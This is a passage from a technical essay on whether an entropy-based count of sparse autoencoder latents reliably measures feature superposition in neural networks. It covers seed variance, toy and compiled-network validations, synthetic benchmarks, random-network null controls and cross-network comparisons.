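
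Something like this seems to happen in real SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs from 96 seeds. Together, the unstable latents in each SAE covered nearly the same low-dimensional part of activation space, but they divided it into different directions, so individual latents rarely reappeared. This is encouraging for F but not enough, because two SAEs could cover the same space with different numbers of latents.

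How much F can vary between seeds depends on the unstable latents' share of total activation, which can be much smaller than their share of the dictionary. Suppose their share of activation is u, and a new seed doubles their effective number without changing anything else. By the chain rule, F is multiplied by $2^u$, which is an increase of under 4% when u is 0.05 and 23% when u is 0.3.

Some evidence suggests the share is small. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents were shared by all nine SAEs and the rarest were unique to one, though a significant number of unshared latents were active more often than shared ones. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

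So F is probably more reproducible than the latents behind it, but this has to be checked for each kind of SAE. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), compared two seeds at three layers and described its training runs as robust to the seed. That does not establish that F is equally robust for a larger dictionary or another design. Agreement between seeds also does not show that F is right, because if every SAE splits the same features in the same way, F will be consistent but too high.

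### Choosing and reporting settings

No setting removes all of these effects, so the aim is to measure and report how much they matter. The following procedure requires a few dozen SAEs for one layer, which is manageable for small networks. For large networks, a smaller grid of settings is still much better than a single SAE.

1. **Standardize the scale.** Divide a layer's activations by one constant so that their average squared length is the same in every measurement, and make sure the latents share a scale. Dividing each neuron separately would change the directions.

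2. **Train a grid of SAEs.** Use at least four dictionary sizes, each double the last, and at least three penalties spaced by factors of about three. Keep the training text and the number of training tokens fixed, since both can affect which latents appear.

3. **Exclude failed SAEs before looking at F.** Set limits in advance for reconstruction error and for the fraction of latents that are never active. This removes the flat curves that come from collapsed latents and prevents anyone from choosing settings because they give a convenient F.

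4. **Plot F against dictionary size for each penalty.** If the curves level off at similar heights, report that value and its range. If the heights differ, report F as a function of the penalty. If F is still rising at the largest size, treat it as specific to that dictionary.

5. **Repeat the main setting with several seeds.** Bereska and colleagues use three to five SAEs per setting when they check stability. Report the spread between seeds separately from the spread between settings. Averaging over more seeds reduces random variation but does nothing about a penalty that consistently merges features.

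6. **Check how much near-duplicates contribute.** Group latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7, add up the shares in each group and recompute F. A large drop suggests that splitting accounts for much of the original value. Repeat this with cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.8, because the choice of 0.7 is only a convention. The check will not detect combined latents such as "blue square" reliably, and it may merge features that are similar but distinct.

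A useful report of F includes the dictionary size, the penalty, the SAE design, the training text and the number of seeds. It also gives the reconstruction error, the average number of active latents per input and the number of latents active at least once. For example, another researcher can try to reproduce an F of 900 if they know it came from a dictionary of 2,048 latents, with 40 active per input and 95% of the variance explained. These details matter even more when comparing networks, because identical settings can split one network's features more than another's.

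## Testing the measure on networks whose features are known

F may be wrong even if it barely changes with the dictionary size, penalty and seed. The most direct check is to measure F where the features are known because someone built the network or generated its activations. Bereska and colleagues did this with small trained networks and with programs compiled into transformers. A much larger synthetic benchmark now exists, but the paper introducing it does not include a test of F.

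### Twenty features through five neurons

The small networks follow the design that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. Each input is a list $f$ of 20 feature values. A value is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The network computes

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b)$$

where $x$ holds the activations of five neurons and $f'$ is the reconstruction of the features. Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction. Elhage and colleagues use the length of a column to determine whether the network represents the feature, since a length near 0 means that the network has dropped it. The training loss multiplies the error on feature i by $0.7^i$, so an error on the first feature counts almost 900 times as much as one on the last.

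Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of these networks, with S ranging from 0.001 (nearly every feature present on every input) to 0.999. They took 10,000 activation samples from each and trained an SAE on these samples alone, with 40 latents and a penalty of 0.1. They compared its results with reference values taken from $W$.

The baseline was the sum of all squared weights divided by the number of neurons. If every represented feature has a column of length 1 and every other column is zero, the sum equals the number of represented features. However, the baseline depends on the scale of the weights, so doubling every weight quadruples it.

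| Measure | Applied to the toy network's weights | Applied to the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based measure | r = 0.99 | r = 0.94 |
| Weight-norm baseline | r = 0.99 | nonlinear relationship, with values of 0.1–0.7 instead of 1–4 |

Bereska and colleagues attribute the baseline's failure to the sparsity penalty, which changes the size of the SAE's weights. The failure is a good reason not to count features from SAE weights, but this baseline was easy to beat because nobody had designed it for SAEs. A harder test would compare entropy with the number of active latents or the order-2 effective number of the same activation shares. If either also reached a correlation of about 0.94, the result would be evidence for the SAE and not for entropy in particular.

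Bereska and colleagues also varied the penalty from 0.001 to 10, the number of input features from 8 to 32, and the dictionary size from 2 to 32 times the layer's width. The correlation stayed high in most of these settings. It fell at a penalty of 10, with dictionaries too small for the features, with very large dictionaries that allowed features to split, and with toy networks that were too small or too large to train reliably. The researchers attributed these failures to the toy models or the SAE training, not to the measure. Someone measuring an unfamiliar network can't obtain F without an SAE and doesn't know whether the dictionary is too small, so this distinction is of little help to them.

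The sparsest networks may also have had too little data. At a sparsity of 0.999, all 20 features are absent from about 98% of inputs. Unless the researchers drew inputs for the SAE differently, 10,000 samples would include only about 200 with any feature present, and each feature would appear about ten times.

### Where the reference values come from

The reference values probably aren't an independent count of features, so the correlation of 0.94 may not be strong evidence for F. Bereska and colleagues describe these values as superposition measured directly from $W$, and the only formulas they give for measuring it are the entropy formula and the weight-norm baseline. They note that $W^{\top}W$ shows how much the feature directions overlap, but they don't derive a separate count from it.

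If the reference values do come from the entropy formula, the 0.94 compares the formula's results on the known weights with its results on the SAE's output. It then tests how well the SAE recovers the shares, which is useful to know because SAEs can split and merge features. But it doesn't test whether the exponential of entropy is a good measure of how much the network represents. The 0.99 may mean only that the two weight formulas agree.

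Different formulas can give very different feature counts for the same network. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies the same kind of toy network but counts represented features with a participation ratio of the squared column lengths. For a network with five columns of length 1, ten of length 0.5 and five of length 0, this ratio is 10, while counting the nonzero columns gives 15.

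| Formula | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Columns longer than 0 | 15 |
| Exponential of entropy, using lengths | 14.1 |
| Exponential of entropy, using squared lengths | 11.9 |
| Participation ratio, using squared lengths | 10 |
| Sum of squared lengths | 7.5 |

The largest result is twice the smallest, although all five formulas use the same known weights. All five would probably correlate strongly across networks with a wide range of sparsity, because they all tend to rise as a network keeps more features. A high correlation therefore does little to show which formula is right.

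Networks trained with equally important features would be a cleaner reference. Guo and colleagues gave their networks 10,000 features, all equally common and important, with an average of 50 present at once. In narrow networks, one group of features had columns of nearly equal length, and the rest had columns with lengths near zero. If k columns have equal length and the rest are zero, the first four formulas in the table all give k. The number of features per neuron rose with width, peaked around the point where the network began to represent every feature, and then fell. Reproducing that rise and fall would be a harder test for F than tracking a number that only rises with sparsity.

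F could also be compared with a reference count that does not use column lengths. This count, based on the packing degree of Shi and colleagues, would be the number of the 20 features that the toy network's output reconstructs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.8.

The design also leaves two possible explanations for the correlation. The 100 networks differed in sparsity, which affects both the weights and the inputs. F could therefore partly reflect how often features are present in the data, not only how many the network represents. To separate the two explanations, one could keep a trained network's weights fixed, change the sparsity of its inputs, train new SAEs and check whether F changes.

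The test also didn't examine how F weights common and rare features, because all 20 features were equally common. Suppose all 20 columns have the same length, but ten of the features are present ten times as often as the other ten. The entropy formula gives 20 when applied to the weights, but only 13.6 when applied to the activations of a perfect SAE. Features in language models differ in frequency by much more than a factor of ten.

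### A high correlation can hide a wrong scale

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, regardless of its intercept or slope. Calibration measures how closely the numbers themselves match. Suppose four networks with five neurons each represent 5, 10, 15 and 20 features, and three methods estimate those counts.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Correlation with true count |
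|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | |
| Method X | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 1 |
| Method Y | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| Method Z | 6 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 0.985 |

Method X doubles every count but keeps the ratios correct, as happens when features split evenly. Method Y ranks the networks correctly but shrinks a fourfold difference between them to 27%. It also gives the first network a ψ of 2.2, although that network has only as many features as neurons. Method Z has the lowest correlation but is by far the most accurate, never off by more than one feature.

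Bereska and colleagues criticise the baseline for having the wrong scale, but in the text they report only a correlation for F. To judge calibration, readers also need the slope and intercept of the best-fitting line and the average error in number of features. Without these, the result supports claims that one toy network represents more features than another, but not claims about ratios or about whether ψ exceeds 1.

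F can even put two networks in the wrong order when their ψ values are close. Suppose the reference values of ψ are spread evenly between 1 and 4, and the errors in F are independent and normally distributed with the same spread throughout. With a correlation of 0.94, F would correctly order two networks about 99% of the time if their ψ differed by 1, 87% if it differed by 0.5, and 75% if it differed by 0.3. Guessing would give 50%. The correlation is high partly because the networks cover a wide range of ψ. Researchers often want to compare two versions of the same network, which may differ much less.

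### Compiled programs

Tracr is a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know in advance what the network computes. Bereska and colleagues compiled two programs with it, one that reverses a sequence ("123" becomes "321") and one that sorts it ("213" becomes "123"). The sequences had up to five symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of five.

They then compressed each network by training a matrix $W$ that maps the residual stream to N dimensions, and computing $\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx)$. They added the ReLU, which the original Tracr compression method lacked, so that the network could filter out small amounts of interference, as the toy networks do. They also trained ordinary transformers of the same shape on both tasks.

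The researchers had expected narrowing the networks to produce many levels of superposition for a controlled validation. Instead, ψ never passed 1. Compiled and trained transformers both settled at about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal network started with 45 dimensions and a ψ of about 0.3. As the researchers narrowed it, ψ rose towards 1. With further narrowing, F fell in step with the width, and performance declined and then collapsed.

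Bereska and colleagues reinterpreted this result as indirect evidence for the measure. They think the two tasks probably lack the sparse features that superposition requires, so F correctly showed almost no superposition. They also think the collapse suggests that F reflects a real limit on capacity.

The best evidence here is that F was about 12 for reversal and the network began to fail at about the same width. Task accuracy doesn't depend on the entropy formula, so this agreement partly checks the scale of F, which the toy correlation doesn't. But the evidence covers only two small tasks, neither involving superposition, so it doesn't show that F is accurate when ψ is above 1.

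The drop in F below that width is weaker evidence. If a layer's activations vary along all N of its dimensions, an accurate SAE needs at least N latents regardless of what the layer represents, so F might fall with the width for that reason alone. The paper is also unclear about which networks this part of the result includes. Its appendix describes measuring compressed models that achieved perfect accuracy, but the main text also reports F for models whose performance had declined.

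The explanation based on sparsity needs a separate test. If "symbol 3 is in this position" is a feature and the symbols are equally common, the feature is absent from four fifths of inputs and never occurs with the feature for another symbol in that position. This is more like the earlier case of three features at 120 degrees, which suits superposition well, than like a set of dense features. The compression training may instead have failed to find an arrangement with overlapping directions. Its loss gave a weight of 1 to matching the original network's internal activations and only 0.01 to matching its output.

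Bereska and colleagues openly say they changed their interpretation, but the change weakens the evidence because they would have counted either result as a success. They took a ψ of 1 as correctly detecting the absence of superposition, and would have taken a ψ above 1 as correctly detecting its presence. Researchers could test the measure more convincingly by making the features of a compiled program sparser and predicting in advance how far ψ can rise before accuracy falls.

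A network's designers can also be mistaken about what it does. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines a toy model that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The model's advantage over a network that computes 50 functions came from training labels that accidentally mixed the inputs. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it. Anyone who had used this model to validate a feature count would have had the wrong reference value.

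### A larger synthetic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, about 21 per dimension. A program, rather than a network, generates the activations by deciding which features are present, giving each one a value and adding up their directions.

These features are more realistic than those in the toy networks. Their base frequencies range from 40% of inputs for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and an input contains 34 features on average. Two thirds of all the features belong to 128 trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can occur only alongside a general one such as "dog". Features directly below the same general feature cannot occur together, as with "dog" and "bird" below "animal". Many features are also weakly correlated. These conditions lead to absorption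 and hedging, so the benchmark can show how much those errors affect a measurement.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each. They scored how well each latent detects its closest feature with F1, which combines the fraction of the latent's activations that are correct with the fraction of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best design reached about 0.88 out of 1. Linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

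An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its latents don't match the features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time to fit the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, had the best reconstructions but matched the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but matched the features worse. Setting a limit on reconstruction error before computing F helps remove failed SAEs, but an SAE that passes may still have the wrong latents.

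Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark would allow a better validation than the toy networks, although they did not compute F. The value of every feature on every input is known, so one can calculate a reference F from the features' activation shares, without using weights. The software can also vary the number of features, so a researcher could create datasets with 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 features in the same number of dimensions, train SAEs with identical settings on each, and report the slope, the average error and how often F ranks the datasets correctly. Training one SAE on the standard benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

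Such a test should also vary the dictionary size, because F can't exceed the number of latents. With 4,096 latents, F would be at most 4,096 for datasets with reference values of 6,000 and 12,000, so the difference between them could disappear.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses this approach to check metrics that researchers use to rank SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data and added three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect "oracle" whose latents are exactly the first 4,096 features. One metric tests whether disabling selected latents removes a bias from a classifier. At some settings, SAEs of higher known quality tended to score worse on it.

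The oracle would be especially useful for testing F because its F is the value that an SAE with 4,096 latents should return if it perfectly recovers those features. Any difference from a trained SAE's F must therefore come from the trained SAE. One of Chanin's damaged SAEs would also show that a plausible F is no evidence that an SAE's decoder directions are right. It has the decoder directions of a good SAE, but shuffled so that each latent has the wrong one. The shuffle would not change F, provided the directions all have the same length, because the formula uses only latent activations.

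### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. Every feature in it has a fixed direction, which is what SAEs are designed for, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model. Likewise, failure on synthetic data would be a strong reason to distrust F, but success would show only that F works when its assumptions hold.

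The benchmark reproduces several results from language models. For example, SAEs detect features less well than supervised probes in both settings, and allowing more active latents catches more occurrences of a feature but also produces more false alarms. This is some reason to expect that rankings of SAE designs carry over to language models. It is much weaker evidence about feature counts, because nobody knows the true count in a language model, so nobody can check whether the synthetic data have a similar one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know realistic values for the number of features, the strength of the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy.

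Data can have a realistic amount of overlap between features but an unrealistic number of features per dimension, which is the quantity ψ is supposed to measure. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15, ignoring sign, with its closest neighbour. They estimate that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a language model with about 2,000 dimensions. That would be around 500,000 features per dimension, compared with 21 in the benchmark.

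Since the right settings are unknown, a validation of F should cover many settings. The software lets researchers vary the correlations, hierarchy, overlap and feature frequencies separately. If F ranks datasets correctly across all these variations, it matters less which one most resembles a language model. If the ranking is wrong when correlations are strong, for example, anyone using F to compare two language models needs evidence that the models' features are not that strongly correlated.

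## Testing the measure against random networks and random dictionaries

A null control repeats a measurement where researchers know that the property of interest is absent. Here, it checks whether F would be just as high if the model, or the SAE, had learned nothing. Unlike the tests on networks with known features, it does not require researchers to know the true feature count.

Three kinds of null control are useful for F:

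- **An untrained network.** Its weights are random, so an SAE can find only structure that comes from the text, the architecture or the random weights themselves. If F is as high as in the trained network, a high F is not evidence that training created features.
- **A frozen dictionary.** This is an SAE trained on the real network's activations, but with latent directions that stay at or near their random starting values. If F is just as high, it does not depend on the SAE having found the network's feature directions.
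- **Artificial activations.** One option is the column shuffle, already described as a reference for the participation ratio. Drawing instead from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance keeps the correlations between neurons but removes any sparse features. If F is as high on the covariance-matched data, it gives no evidence of structure beyond what the covariance already shows.

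### SAEs on untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | original starting values | original starting values |
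| Re-randomized, including embeddings | matched noise | matched noise |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | trained | matched noise |
| Control | new noise each time a token occurs | trained |

"Matched noise" has the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it replaces. Most of the SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, kept 32 latents active per token, and were trained on 100 million tokens.

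Heap and colleagues scored how easily the latents could be explained by having a language model write a description of each one from examples of text that activated it. The model then saw texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the description, which markings were correct. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and randomized versions also generally had reconstruction scores closer to each other's than to the control's. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on a billion tokens for two of the model sizes and got similar results.

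The overlap was weaker in small models. In Pythia-70M, the randomized versions had relatively low explanation scores. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores clearly separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Model size therefore matters when choosing a network for a null control.

The latents on random networks were easy to explain because many responded to a single token. One latent from a step-0 model was active on "trainers", whether the text was about shoes or tennis coaches. Another, from a re-randomized model, was active on the letters "lat" in both a newspaper's web address and the surname Dovlatov. A token starts with the same embedding wherever it occurs, and random layers can preserve enough of that consistency for an SAE to detect it. The control removes that consistency, which explains its low scores.

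Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. The spread stayed low in random models but increased in the later layers of trained models, where, for example, one latent responded to several phrases about economic development. So the SAEs found different latents in trained and random models, but average explanation scores did not show the difference.

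Random layers may also create some of the apparent sparsity. In a small experiment, Heap and colleagues generated activations from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions and compared them with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs could represent the feature data much more sparsely than the noise at the same reconstruction quality. The difference nearly disappeared after both datasets passed through a random two-layer network, whose outputs were fairly sparse even when its input was noise.

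### Tests that do separate trained from random

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) ran a similar comparison with more demanding tests. It trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with the model's final weights and once with its random step-0 weights. SAEs on the trained model scored only slightly better on automated explanation, but much better on most tests that use human labels. In sparse probing, for example, a classifier must detect a labelled concept, such as a person's profession, from one or a few latents. On the random model, classifiers using SAE latents did no better than classifiers using individual residual-stream values.

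The exception was targeted probe perturbation, which favoured the random model. This test disables the latents most relevant to one class and checks whether the classifier for that class gets worse while the others stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores between networks, because the test measures changes in accuracy and the random model's classifiers start with much lower accuracy. They designed their metrics to compare SAEs on one network, so even a metric that is valid for that purpose can mislead when used to compare networks.

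Classifiers given the whole residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so a random network can preserve a lot of information about its input. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE on a random network may faithfully describe what that network does. A high F there may correctly indicate that the activations are diverse, but that diversity did not come from training.

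F uses no labels, and neither do the reconstruction scores that often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones. This is some reason to doubt that F would distinguish them reliably, though F measures something different and could still do so.

### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE instead. They used one layer of Llama-3-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B, with 32 times as many latents as dimensions and 500 million training tokens. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

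- The frozen decoder has fixed random decoder directions, but its encoder still trains.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move each direction, as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder has fixed random encoder directions, while the activation thresholds and the decoder still train.

A baseline's main scores are close to those of full training: 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on automated explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language.

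But these scores come from different baselines. For one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, no baseline matched full training on every score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
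| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across both models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. Each comparison used only three seeds per SAE, so the 19 non-significant results do not show that the SAEs were equally good.

Some of the close scores are also weaker evidence than they look. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The editing score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5, and on that layer the test could hardly distinguish a good SAE from a useless one. On layer 12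 of Gemma-2-2B, the scores are well above 0.5, so the close match between the soft-frozen and fully trained SAEs is more informative.

Shi and colleagues cite the soft-frozen result as an example of high scores from directions that barely move from their random initialization. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves a lot of room to learn. A latent direction could combine 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of a perpendicular feature direction, and its cosine similarity with the feature would then be 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, ignoring sign. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature. This makes close alignment very unlikely but does not rule out partial alignment. The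 soft-frozen result therefore shows that SAEs can score well without closely matching the features, but it does not show that they can score well without learning.

The frozen decoder is a stricter null control for the directions, and fully trained SAEs clearly outperformed it on reconstruction and causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each metric.

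### The null value of F is not zero

A random baseline is easiest to interpret when its expected score is known, such as 50% for guessing between two equally common classes. Many measures of representations have no such fixed reference score. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested measures of whether an encoder has recovered the true factors behind its data. One of them, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each true factor with a different encoder output so that the correlations are as high as possible, then averages those correlations.

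When an encoder has many outputs and is tested on few samples, some outputs correlate with the factors by chance. Joshi and colleagues replaced the encoder with random noise, which scored 0.83 out of 1 when there were half as many outputs as samples. They recommend using far more samples than outputs and reporting the score for random noise beside the real encoder's score.

The null score needs measuring in each setting, because a rule based on the ratio of outputs to samples is not enough. For m outputs and n samples, Joshi and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit of

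$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

up to a constant. Without the constant, this gives 0.57 for 5 outputs and 10 samples but only 0.11 for 500 outputs and 1,000 samples, although the ratio is the same.

The null value of F can be as high as the number of latents in the dictionary. Suppose the activations are Gaussian noise with equal variance in all 512 dimensions, and an SAE has 2,048 random directions of equal length and the same constant for each latent. Every latent then has the same expected total, so with enough samples F is close to 2,048 and ψ is close to 4. Bereska and colleagues would classify this layer as in superposition, although it contains no features.

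A random dictionary can also hide a large difference between layers. Suppose instead that all the activations lie along one line through the origin, with a Gaussian spread around zero, and set the constants to zero. Each latent's share is then proportional to how closely its random direction aligns with that line, ignoring sign. F is then about 75% of the dictionary size, or 1,540. A trained SAE would need only two latents, one for each side of zero, so its F would be about 2.

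| Activations | F with random directions | F with a trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in 512 dimensions | about 2,048 | unknown, but possibly high |
| One line through the origin | about 1,540 | about 2 |

With a random dictionary, F mostly reflects the number of latents. If a trained SAE on a real network gave a similar F, that value would more likely come from the dictionary size than from the network's features.

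Noise can even have a higher F than data with clear features. In the earlier example, three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and one feature is present at a time. An SAE with twelve latents can reconstruct these activations using only three, so F can be 3. Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance forms a round cloud. Spreading all twelve latents evenly around the plane reconstructs the cloud more sparsely and accurately than using three, and F is then 12. A trained network may therefore have a lower F than its null control because its activations are more structured.

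### An experiment for F

Heap et al., Karvonen et al. and Korznikov et al. did not report F, so their results do not show how it behaves on random networks. The token spread that Heap et al. measured is also an entropy, but it describes how one latent's activation is divided among tokens, while F describes how all activation is divided among latents. If 1,000 equally active latents each respond to a different token, every latent has the lowest possible token spread, but F is 1,000.

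This example also suggests that F may mostly measure the text's vocabulary in a random network. If most latents track single tokens with similar strength, F will be close to the effective number of distinct tokens in the text, which can be calculated from token counts alone. An F close to that number would suggest that this is happening.

Pythia-70M is a practical choice for the experiment because Bereska and colleagues have already reported F for it, its step-0 weights are public, and its layers are small. The main measurement could use the output of the MLP for which they gave both 5,600 and 10,000, with the following conditions:

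1. the trained network
2. the step-0 network and several re-randomized networks with different seeds
3. Gaussian activations with the same mean and covariance as those of the trained network
4. a frozen-decoder SAE on the trained network's activations

The re-randomized networks should have random embeddings too, since trained embeddings already contain learned structure. The network at step 0 is also a useful comparison because it is where training starts, but its weights may differ greatly in size from the trained ones. Re-randomization keeps the trained weight sizes, so a difference in F between the re-randomized and trained networks is less likely to come from scale alone.

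All conditions should use new SAEs with the same dictionary sizes, number of training tokens and activation scale. The same sparsity penalty may leave many more latents active in one condition than in another, so the conditions should also be compared at matched average numbers of active latents. The frozen-decoder condition shouldn't use the usual tied weights, because freezing the decoder would also freeze the encoder directions. It needs to be compared with a learned SAE that also has separate encoder weights and decoder directions of length 1.

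| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| F is similar in the trained and random networks | A high F is not evidence of learned features |
| F is higher in the trained network than in all the random ones | Training probably spread activation over more latents |
| F is lower in the trained network than in all the random ones | Training probably concentrated activation on fewer latents |
| F is similar for real and covariance-matched activations | F gives no evidence of structure beyond the covariance |
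| F is similar for learned and frozen dictionaries | F does not depend on finding the network's feature directions |

Whether a trained network's F counts as similar to that of random networks depends on how much F varies among the random ones. If the trained network has an F of 5,600 and the random ones range from 4,900 to 5,900, the trained value is unremarkable. If the random ones range from 1,800 to 2,100, training has clearly changed how activation is distributed.

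Even a clear difference in F would not measure how many features the network learned. If F rose from 2,000 before training to 2,200 after it, training might have added a few features, or it might have replaced all the single-token latents with latents for more abstract properties. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the latents themselves, for example with the token spread or with labelled tests such as sparse probing. A higher F than in every null control would still be useful evidence, because it would show that the text, the architecture and random weights are not enough to explain the value.

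## Comparing two networks or two training stages

Two values of F can support a comparison even if neither is a correct count. Let T be the effective number of features that an ideal SAE would find in a layer, and suppose that the measured value is always

$$F = cT$$

with the same c for both layers. Dividing one F by the other removes c, so the ratio is right even though nobody knows c. Claims about order need less. F only has to rise whenever T rises, by the same rule in both layers. If the rule were $F = 10\sqrt{T}$, layers with a T of 100 and 400 would have an F of 100 and 200, which gives the right order but half the true ratio.

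If the SAEs distort the layers by different factors, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{F_A}{F_B} = \frac{c_A}{c_B} \cdot \frac{T_A}{T_B}$$

and the order is right only if the mismatch between the factors is smaller than the real difference between the layers. A threefold difference survives a twofold mismatch, but a 10% difference needs factors that agree to within about 10%. The same applies to two checkpoints of one network, because training can change how an SAE divides up the activations as well as what the network represents.

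### Identical settings do not guarantee a common factor

Bereska and colleagues advise comparing networks under identical SAE settings. This assumes that the settings affect both networks equally, but feature splitting can make their effects unequal.

Suppose network A has 100 effective features and network B has 110. In A, the latents that together account for a fifth of total activation each split evenly into four, which multiplies F by $4^{0.2}$, or 1.32. No latents split in B, so the measured values are 132 and 110, and A appears to have 20% more features when it has 9% fewer. This could happen even with the same dictionary size, penalty and training text if, for example, A's features vary more from input to input, so that extra latents reduce the SAE's loss more.

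The calculation also works in reverse, to find how much splitting would produce a given ratio between two networks that are really equal.

| Measured ratio | Share that must split in two | Share that must split in four | Share that must split in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26% | 13% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 29% | 18% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | impossible | 100% | 60% |

A 20% difference in effective feature count could arise if latents with 13% of the activation each split into four in only one network. A fourfold difference would require latents with nearly all the activation to split this way. Splitting is therefore much less likely to explain a large difference than a small one.

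### Equal penalties are unequal at different activation scales

A difference in the overall size of the activations can affect every latent at once. Suppose one network's activations are c times another's but otherwise identical. For a fixed dictionary, the SAE's loss on the larger activations is

$$\left\|cx - \sum_i z_i d_i\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Writing each latent activation as $z_i = c\,u_i$ turns this into

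$$c^2\left(\left\|x - \sum_i u_i d_i\right\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_i u_i\right)$$

The factor of $c^2$ does not change which values minimize the loss, so training on the larger activations with a penalty of λ is equivalent to training on the original ones with a penalty of λ/c.

The earlier example of ten features, two strong and eight weak, shows how much the activation scale can affect F. The values below use a penalty of 0.1.

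| Activation scale c | Effective penalty | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.8 |

The features and their relative strengths are the same in every row. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) argues that a useful sparsity measure must not change when all activations are multiplied by the same factor. Rescaling only the latent activations leaves F unchanged, because the factor cancels in the shares. But the whole procedure does not meet this requirement, because the SAE is trained with a fixed penalty.

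The usual remedy is to rescale the activations by one constant, as recommended earlier. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, does this so that the same penalty suits different layers, whose activations can otherwise differ in length by several orders of magnitude.

Scaling by a single constant works badly when a few tokens have massive activations. If one token in 500 has activations 100 times longer than the others, it raises the average squared length 21-fold. Dividing by the square root of that average leaves the ordinary tokens' activations 4.6 times too short, so the penalty on them is effectively 4.6 times too strong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests several remedies on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. One filters out any training activation whose length, after centring, is more than ten times the median.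 Another divides every activation vector by its own length. The filter is simpler for comparing F, because giving every input the same length also changes the activation shares used to compute F.

### Matching two measurements

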